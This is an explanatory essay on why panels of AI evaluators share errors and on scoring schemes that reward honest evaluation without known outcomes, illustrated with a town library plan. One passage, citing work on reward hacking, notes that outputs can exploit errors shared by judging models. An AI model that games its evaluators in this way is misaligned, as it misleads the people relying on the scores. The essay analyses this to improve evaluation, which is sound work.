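$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$. Hiring more judges with the same correlation barely helps:

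| Judges | Effective number at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

The ceiling is $1/\varphi$, or about 2.56 judges.

The formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, so somebody has to know the right answers to a sample of items. The correlation between their verdicts is not a substitute, because accurate judges also agree when they are right. The effective number measures how much of the judges' error can be removed by averaging, not how accurate they are.

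### Nine models on the same claims

The figure of 0.391 comes from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether the first sentence of a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to deciding whether a study supports a claim. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, they chose the better of two AI answers.

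Kohli also simulated what the majority would have scored if the same models had made their errors independently. The simulation kept each model's typical mistakes and allowed for some items being harder than others.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
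| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did worse than its best member on three datasets and about the same on MNLI. But Kohli identified the best member using the correct answers, which the council would not have. On MNLI, a judge picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 percentage points less than the panel.

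The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. But nine equally accurate, independent judges would be wrong in only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers, compared with 9.1% for these models.

The models were also unanimous on 32% of items, whereas nine independent judges who were each right 67.5% of the time on every item would all be right on only about 3%. Sasahara and colleagues suggest treating so little dissent as a possible sign of shared error. It isn't proof, because easy questions also produce agreement.

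Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

#### Better ways to count the votes

A majority vote treats every judge equally. Kohli compared it with the Dawid–Skene method from 1979, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the majority vote. The method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, so it can overestimate the reliability of judges who make the same errors.

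Weighting each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points. Across the four datasets, neither of these methods closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

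Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the votes and that no way of counting them can fix it. This is true for the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, since no set of weights can recover an answer that no model gave. But 11% is not a general limit on what weighting can achieve. On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed almost half the gap (6.5 of the 14 points), though somebody would first have to identify that judge.

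#### When a wrong answer is a minority view

In the first three datasets, the "correct" answer was the one chosen by the largest number of 100 human annotators. If 45 annotators say "neither", 40 say "implies" and 15 say "contradicts", a model that answers "implies" gets the item wrong. If nine models all answer "implies", the study records nine correlated errors, even though that answer may be a legitimate minority reading. A third of the items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most.

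Ambiguity probably explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. The effective number of independent judges was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor because the right answer was whatever most of the annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

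### When two evaluators accept the same false claim

Often one model simply checks another's verdict, and a person looks only at the cases where they disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the errors that get through, which they call *false agreement*. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two evaluators accept, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors on those claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

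$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest is the additional overlap due to correlation.

Suppose one evaluator accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same false claim $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$ of the time, or 5 times in 1,000. The overlap is greatest when the first evaluator accepts every false claim that the second accepts. Both then accept 50 false claims in 1,000, and checking the second evaluator's judgments against the first's exposes none of these errors. The correlation in this case is about 0.69. It can't reach 1 because the first evaluator accepts twice as many false claims as the second.

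The two evaluators have the same individual error rates in both cases, but ten times as many false claims get through in the second.

#### Using contradictions to find shared errors

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, so exactly one of the two must be true, and show the two to the evaluators separately.

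For example, the council could ask about "the study covered at least four libraries" and "the study covered fewer than four libraries". An evaluator that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two evaluators that do this must have made the same mistake. The council can count such cases without opening the study. The count divided by the number of pairs is a lower bound on false agreement, called the *consistency floor*.

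Suppose the council tries 100 pairs. On 10, both evaluators accept the false claim, and on 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The floor is therefore 6%, while the real rate is 10%. On the other four pairs, both evaluators accept "at least four libraries" and reject "fewer than four". These verdicts are wrong but consistent, so they look the same as correct ones.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts can't raise the floor any further without assumptions about which claims are true. The method also works worst on evaluators trained to be consistent, because they rarely contradict themselves. A floor of zero therefore isn't evidence that two evaluators are independent.

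One study tested 15 open-weight models on claims with known answers. On three of the four datasets with paired claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove errors in only 2% to 11%. These figures correct for the models' tendency to answer "yes" to everything, which would otherwise make contradictions more common and the minimum error rate they prove look more useful.

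#### Models from different families

A common precaution is to use models from different developers, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Liu's study of independent solvers and Kohli's study both found that error correlations were only slightly lower across families than within them. In Kohli's study, they were about 0.39 across families and 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair in that study was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the full panel's 2.18.

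Gorbett and colleagues also measured false agreement directly, using *probes*, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

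The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two evaluators each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept $4\% + 0.36 \times 16\% \approx 9.8\%$ of false claims. Replacing one evaluator to lower the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 8.2%, but if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, it rises back to 9.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing the rate at which each evaluator accepts false claims to 15% would lower it to about 6.8%.

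Gorbett and colleagues found the same when they compared probes with the models' written answers. The probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. A council choosing a second evaluator should therefore check its accuracy before considering who built it.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

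Scores out of ten raise the same problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a panel in which each judge's score is the output's true quality, plus an error common to all the judges, plus the judge's own error. Averaging $k$ judges gives

$$\text{variance of the panel's error} = \text{variance of the common error} + \frac{\text{variance of each judge's own error}}{k}$$

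Suppose the judges' shared error has a variance of 1 and each judge's own error has a variance of 4. The error in the panel's average score then has a variance of 2 with four judges and 1.04 with a hundred, and it never falls below 1.

Disagreement between judges reflects only the errors they don't share, so a panel whose members disagree widely may still have an accurate average. A shared error does more damage when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many outputs, because this can favour outputs that exploit the error.

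Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that the judges share. If three judges all give a library design 8 out of 10, the design may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have received three extra points for attractive drawings. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can settle which is true. The council needs something from outside the panel, such as a measured outcome or an assumption it can defend. Pairs of contradictory claims can reveal some shared errors because exactly one claim in each pair is true, and that fact doesn't depend on the judges.

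#### Forecasts that err together

Models share errors in forecasting too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That figure overstates the shared bias. Every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome, so a surprising event makes all their errors larger. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither did anything wrong. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias. If current models still do this, the council could ask three of them whether library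 visits will rise and get three overoptimistic answers.

#### Comparing instead of scoring

Some shared errors cancel when evaluators compare two options. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models predict how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country.

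If the models overstate support for a policy by ten points everywhere, they can still estimate the difference between France and Japan correctly. But their average error was about 20 percentage points for a single country and 17 for the difference between two, so comparing countries helped only a little. Zerhoudi also used survey results from seven countries to correct the predictions for the other five, which reduced their average error from about 19 points to 13. The correction did not change how much the models disagreed, so nobody could have detected the error by comparing the models with each other.

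Comparing two designs for the library removes a bias towards attractive drawings if both designs have them, but the bias affects the comparison in full if only one does.

### Models that agree with each other more than with people

A more recent study, *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on a task that requires interpretation. The models read 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions and diagnosed what had gone wrong for the pupil. They could choose from five explanations, such as a slip in carrying out the right method, or say that the extract didn't contain enough information.

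The models agreed well with each other (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78) but less well with the human reference answers (0.52 to 0.60). Their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.57 with the human answers, no better than the best single model.

Whatever the reference answer was, the three models' most common mistake was to say that the pupil had misunderstood a mathematical concept. They did this in 35% of the cases where the human raters had concluded that nobody could tell. In one extract, the recording became unclear partway through a division that had been correct so far, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual misunderstanding. All three had received the same instructions and worked examples, which may have encouraged the same mistakes.

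The human answers were also uncertain. The two raters agreed at a kappa of only 0.59 before they discussed 29 disputed cases and settled on final answers, so each model matched the reference about as well as the raters had first matched each other. The study is good evidence that the models share a way of reading pupils' mistakes, but weaker evidence that they are wrong whenever they differ from the reference. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models decide which papers to include in a literature review. The models agreed closely but were often wrong, so combining them brought little benefit.

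Confidence doesn't reliably expose these errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), students gave GPT-4.1 graduate science questions and collected a batch of fifty answers to each. In 77% of the batches, at least 80% of the answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those batches.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option:

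| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from each model's usual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The models tended to repeat these shared mistakes across most attempts. The sample is very small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, in which case the models agreed on those questions because they were right.

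### Why some panels work anyway

These results seem to conflict with Liu's, in which a panel of models chose correct answers better than a single model did. Lower correlation doesn't explain the difference, because Liu's cross-family correlation was 0.47, higher than Kohli's 0.39. By the formula, four models with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent judges.

The form of the answer is part of the explanation. The effective number reflects how often judges are wrong together, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. On Liu's 60 competition mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number up to 999, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, they did on 14.3% of questions, and a unanimous answer was right only 70% of the time.

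Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. The format can't be the whole reason, because the rate was only 3.0% on GPQA, which offers four options instead of ten, and 4.0% on olympiad problems with open answers. The rate must also depend on how tempting a particular wrong answer is.

Kohli also set a harder test than Liu, comparing a panel with the best of nine judges. Liu mostly compared a panel with one model's own attempts to pick its best answer.

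Liu's models also solved each problem without reading other answers, while the RewardBench judges compared finished answers. None of these studies had the same panel both solve and grade the same questions, so it is unclear how much of Liu's success came from solving rather than grading, and how much came from open answers.

Grading panels can work well when the evidence is plain. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to check product listings, for example whether the text shows that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but their majority still outperformed each of them. An expert reviewed 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none, so an error rate much above 3% is unlikely for those verdicts. The panel's overall accuracy of 95% is less certain, because the researchers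 accepted most labels without review when the panel agreed with them. Model diversity also helped, since three model families with one prompt each did better (91.8%) than one family with three prompts (89.9%).

Evaluators can check directly whether a listing includes the words "silver finish", but they have to infer a pupil's reasoning from a few words. The library plan raises both kinds of question. A panel could reliably check whether the budget includes a new roof, but it would be much less reliable at judging whether three university libraries are a good guide to a town library. If nine models all rate the café as worth the loss of the quiet rooms, their agreement may reflect a shared preference that the residents don't have, and there is no answer key to reveal this.

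## Rewarding honest evaluation when no outcome will arrive

A panel can also mislead the council when its members don't report what they think. Reading a research review carefully takes hours, and a frank verdict may annoy a colleague. A proper scoring rule would reward care and honesty, but it needs an outcome, and no event next year will show whether the review was sound. The council could instead pay each evaluator based on how their report compares with the others'. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such methods.

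### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme rewards two evaluators when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 in a game for labelling images, in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. To score, the player should type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. Because the scheme rewards guessing the popular answer, it loses the expert's extra knowledge.

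*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem with ratings. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreeing with other buyers would encourage the first buyer to hide the bad experience.

Their numerical example also applies to the library plan. Suppose half of all research reviews are sound. A careful reader forms a good impression of a sound review 85% of the time and of a weak one 45% of the time. A reader with a poor impression should conclude that the review is probably weak, but that the next reader still has a 54% chance of forming a good impression. If the council pays for matching answers, this reader earns more on average by reporting "good".

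### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution, *peer prediction*, published in 2005, pays each reader for how well their report predicts another reader's report. If a reader reports "good", the organiser forecasts a 71% chance that the other reader will also say "good". If the reader reports "poor", the organiser puts that chance at 54%. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to compare the forecast with the other reader's actual report.

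With the logarithmic score, written here so that higher is better, a reader with a poor impression expects

$$\text{honest report: } 0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

$$\text{false report: } 0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

Honest evaluations earn more because the organiser has already accounted for good impressions being common. The organiser can make the payments positive by adding a constant. Multiplying them all by a larger number can compensate for the effort of careful reading, or outweigh a bribe if the organiser knows roughly how large it is.

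The method requires the organiser to know how common sound reviews are and how readers react to them, and the readers to share those beliefs. It also requires that readers have no other clues about each other's reports. Miller and colleagues mention an economist on a mixed panel who can guess what computer scientists will like, and who may adjust a report to suit them.

Each reader must also expect the others to be honest. If the others are honest, no reader gains by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium, but it is not the only one. If every reader says "good" without opening the review, each earns $\ln 0.71 \approx -0.34$, while honest readers average about −0.63. A reader who says "poor" instead earns $\ln 0.54 \approx -0.62$. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, because the reports no longer depend on the review.

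Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple version of peer prediction over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more honest. The experiment favoured the flat fee, since telling the truth took no effort and the repetition made coordination easy. But on a long research review, a flat fee gives people no financial reason to read carefully.

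*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proves that a small change to the payments can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. Readers then have a good reason to expect honesty from each other, but the other equilibria still exist.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities in advance. Each evaluator gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. The prediction earns a score for accuracy, and the answer earns an *information score*:

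$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{share of the panel that gave the answer}}{\text{average share that the panel predicted}}$$

Suppose 40% of the panel say the evidence doesn't support the claim about open-plan layouts, while the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 25%. The answer "unsupported" scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = \ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$. The other 60% answer "supported", against an average prediction of 75%, so they score $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$. The majority answer gets a negative score because it was less common than the panel predicted.

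Honest reports have higher expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A reader who finds the review poor should expect that opinion to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts. With the probabilities from the peer prediction example and a large panel, that reader expects an information score of about 0.15 for reporting the opinion and −0.19 for hiding it.

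This argument requires evaluators to start with the same beliefs and to draw the same conclusions from the same impression. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start with very different beliefs. Dishonest equilibria also remain. If everyone swapped "supported" and "unsupported" in both their answers and their predictions, they would earn the same as if they were honest.

The formula is hard to explain, so researchers usually just tell participants that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. Another group, asked about a hypothetical donation, said they would give 77%. A third group was asked the same hypothetical question but told that honesty would earn them the most, and they said 47%. Telling people this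 seems to have removed most of the exaggeration, but it might have done so whatever formula the researchers used.

There is less evidence about the formula itself. In another of their experiments, participants saw their scores but no statement about honesty, and they gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this whole family of methods is too weak to recommend them for policy or business yet.

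#### Surprisingly popular answers

In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Prelec, Seung and McCoy treat an answer as more likely to be true if it is more common than people predicted, as Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* explains. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting among the fields where researchers have applied the method.

On the open-plan claim, the council would side with the 40% who said "unsupported". That choice makes sense if those evaluators noticed that the study covered only three university libraries and expected most readers to miss this. The majority, not having noticed the limit, would have predicted that most others would agree with them.

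But a mistake can be surprisingly popular too. If the 40% had misread a table, and few people expected that error, the rule would pick the mistake. Overcoming Bias points out that the method could apply to almost any topic, even the morality of abortion. On such a question, the method could show that an opinion is more common than people think, but that isn't a reason to adopt the opinion.

### Reciprocal scoring

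In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other team to be careful and accurate should give their own best estimate.

The scheme allows questions that no event could settle. Conditional forecasts can make a life-saving health measure look harmful, so Karger and colleagues ask how many people would die if the government introduced the measure immediately and nothing else changed. The other team can estimate that number even though nobody can observe it.

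Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might be lazy. Suppose three people have to predict how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They might all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. If everyone knows that one of the three always models the question carefully, the others have to do so too if they want to win, provided that careful modelling leads everyone to the same answer.

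Forecasters may also ignore information that only they have. To counter this, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$, so a forecaster who has read the article should use it. But if each person's chance is only 0.1%, the chance that they all miss it is about 95%, and the forecaster does better to ignore it. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives people little reason to report a danger that almost nobody else would notice.

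#### Comparing it with outcome scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the incentives on ten questions whose outcomes would become known, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks later. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win a bonus for forecasts close to the outcomes, as measured by a Brier score. Another could win it for forecasts close to those of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. In the control group, a lottery decided who won.

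| Bonus depended on | Participants | Error in central forecast | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

These are the median participant's standardised errors, so lower is better. For the central forecast, reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring ($p = 0.40$), and both clearly beat the control group. Across the full range of estimates for each question, from very low to very high, outcome scoring was somewhat better ($p = 0.03$). The two groups with accuracy bonuses spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

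This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test the proposed method. As Lehmann points out, the participants predicted the judgments of a panel of experts instead of each other's. They had good reason to think the experts would be close to the truth, which gave them a stronger incentive to be accurate than a panel of their peers would have.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Lehmann reports that the teams' median estimates were fairly similar. Since nobody can observe the true effects, the similarity can't show whether the teams were right or had read the same mistaken research. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for even more distant questions and for judging how insightful an explanation is.

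### Markets that settle themselves

In Srinivasan and colleagues' prediction market, forecasters report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every report, the market has a fixed probability of closing. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and the market pays everyone else using the final forecast in place of the outcome.

Each of these forecasters earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was $q_0$, the new one is $q$ and the final one is $r$, the payment is

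$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose a forecaster raises the probability that a policy worked from 50% to 70%. If the market ends at 80%, the forecaster earns about 0.17. If it ends at 40%, the forecaster loses about 0.17. Forecasters who all repeat the starting forecast earn nothing, whereas this lazy equilibrium would earn them high rewards in ordinary peer prediction.

The last report can stand in for the truth because the last forecaster knows the most. They have their own information and everything they can infer from the earlier reports. An earlier forecaster can't predict which way later information will move the forecast, so their best guess at the final forecast is what they believe now.

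A forecaster might still exaggerate to influence those who come later. This influence fades as others add their own information, but it would remain strong near the end, so the last few forecasters get a flat fee. The market closes at random, so nobody knows in advance whether they are near the end. If the market has a 10% chance of closing after each report and the last three forecasters get the flat fee, a forecaster's report has a $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ chance of counting towards their pay.

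Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough forecasters are informed and if forecasters are rational, share the same starting beliefs and have information that is independent once the truth is fixed. AI models that learned from the same documents can easily break the last condition. If they all overlook how few libraries a study covered, a longer market only makes their shared mistake look better established. A forecaster who notices the problem may even lose money, because later forecasters see the forecast but not the reason for it.

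### Paying for evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) let traders submit their reasons too. Their main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a task. Traders bet on the winner and can also submit test questions with answers. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, each model's score, $\theta$, is the share it answered correctly.

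The market draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta/\tau}$, where $\theta$ is a model's score and the organiser chooses $\tau$. If two models answer 70% and 60% of the questions correctly and $\tau$ is 0.05, the stronger model wins with probability $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 88\%$.

The lottery discourages traders from hiding evidence. Without it, one awkward question could reverse a close result. Under the lottery, cutting the stronger model's lead from ten percentage points to nine lowers its chance of winning only from 88% to about 86%. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who submits all their evidence and their true belief is following a strategy close to the best one, whatever the other traders do. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, where honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too.

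But a trader's "true belief" here is about how the market will settle. If most of the questions test simple arithmetic, an honest trader will bet on the model good at arithmetic, even if another model is better at the whole task. Outsiders can at least read the questions and notice this, which they couldn't do if the market settled on a final forecast.

Somebody also has to check the evidence. Hossain and colleagues consider peer prediction unsuitable because the people checking the evidence may also have bet on the result. They instead propose an AI judge whose decisions traders can challenge by putting down a deposit. Judging test questions is fairly easy with an answer key. For the claim about open-plan layouts, the judge would have to decide whether each study supports the claim, and it could repeat the plan's misreading of the studies.

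### Settling real disputes by vote

Some systems already settle disputes over large sums of money by vote. UMA, for example, decides many bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* explains that anyone can propose a result by putting down a deposit, and anyone can dispute it in the same way. People who own UMA's tokens then vote on the disputed result, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.

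People traded more than $240 million on a Polymarket bet about whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. After news outlets published pictures of him in formal clothes, the market first resolved to "yes". The token holders then changed it to "no", arguing that a similar outfit had not counted as a suit in an earlier ruling. Everyone could see what Zelensky wore, but the market had never defined a suit, so more evidence would not have helped.

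Another 2025 dispute, over whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April, had a clearer answer. According to Gensyn, one person with over a quarter of the voting tokens forced a "yes" without any evidence of a deal, settling $7 million in bets. Gensyn also cites a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, a voter had money on the result.

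Gensyn, some of whose staff co-wrote *Evidence Markets*, is developing its own system. It proposes that an AI model, fixed before betting starts, should give the first answer, and that overturning this answer should take much more than half the votes. Gensyn calculates that if the model is right 95% of the time, the best threshold is 95% of the votes. This threshold would protect correct answers well, but when the model is wrong, somebody with just over 5% of the votes could stop everyone else from correcting it.

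Kleros, an online arbitration service, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority gain money, and those who vote against it can lose part of their deposit. This again rewards agreement, so jurors are tempted to guess what other people will say.

EigenLayer, a platform on which people deposit cryptocurrency as a guarantee of good behaviour, also uses votes to punish faults. It calls a fault "intersubjective" if a program can't prove it but reasonable observers would agree it happened. Such a fault can still be a matter of fact, unlike the answer to an intersubjective task such as choosing between a café and quiet rooms.

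Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, propose using EigenLayer to check whether computers in a network run the AI model they are supposed to run. Validators ask every computer the same questions and flag computers whose answers are unusual. In a test with three models, the differences between models were 32 to 65 times the scatter in one model's answers. That comparison is misleading because the formulas add up the differences across 1,536 dimensions but average the scatter. On the same scale, the ratio is only about 0.8 to 1.7. Averaging repeated answers could still separate the models, but the method can only find outliers, so if most computers ran the wrong model, it would flag the ones running the right one.

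### Honest reports of a shared mistake

Most of these guarantees concern honesty. Peer prediction can make it worthwhile for evaluators to report their impressions, but it can't make those impressions accurate. If all the evaluators trust long, detailed reviews, they can honestly rate a long but weak review "good", and the method will reward them well.

It may also penalise the one reader who sees the problem. Suppose this reader knows that 95% of the others will say "good". With the payments from the earlier example, an honest report of "poor" has an expected score of about −0.62, compared with about −0.39 for "good". The payments are designed for readers whose only evidence about each other is their own impression of the review, but this reader also knows how most of the others will answer.

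Any guarantee about truth needs an additional assumption or a check from outside the panel. Self-resolving markets, for example, assume that later forecasters bring independent information. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers cases where a trusted evaluator can check a few items, as when a teaching assistant checks some of the grades students give each other. Its method rewards evaluators for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on the checked items and gives them a flat reward on the rest. This gives stronger incentives than many forms of peer prediction, with fewer checks.

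No further fact could prove the residents wrong about the café, so the council needs their honest opinions. The Bayesian truth serum was designed for subjective answers of this kind. It still matters whom the council asks, since a panel of architects could honestly report a preference that the residents don't share.

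## Using known outcomes to calibrate judges and predictors

Honest evaluators can share a mistake that doesn't show in their reports, but a few known outcomes may expose it. Although the council can't yet know how its library plan will turn out, it can find out how twenty earlier library projects went and test its evaluators on those.

### Seed questions

Cooke's *Classical Model* (1991) combines experts' estimates and gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For example, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used questions about past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of future changes.

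Experts usually answer with a low, a middle and a high value. They believe the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, the truth should fall outside the low-to-high range on about one of ten seed questions.

Suppose two builders each give a range and a middle value for the cost of each of ten finished libraries. One cost falls below the first builder's ranges and one above, while two fall below the second builder's ranges and two above. The remaining costs split evenly around each builder's middle values. Cooke's *calibration score* is a p-value, roughly the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would do at least this badly. The first builder scores about 0.83 and the second about 0.10.

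A builder could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The method therefore multiplies the calibration score by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the builders' information scores are 1.0 and 1.5, the products are 0.83 and 0.15, so the first builder gets about 85% of the weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold get no weight.

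Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Experts need testing because fewer than a third of those in the studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*, an article on the method. Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested the weighted panel on the rest. The weighted panel had a better combined score than a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and the weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple averages. Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results.

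The main weakness is the small number of seed questions, often about ten. If one of the second builder's four misses had fallen inside the range, the calibration score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.31. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes critics' further objections that the weights depend on which seeds the organiser picks and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

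Seeds are easier to collect for AI models, which can answer hundreds in minutes. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. Weighting the models by plain accuracy gave about 85.1%, however many seeds the researchers used. The improvement is real but small, as it was when Kohli reweighted a panel of nine judges.

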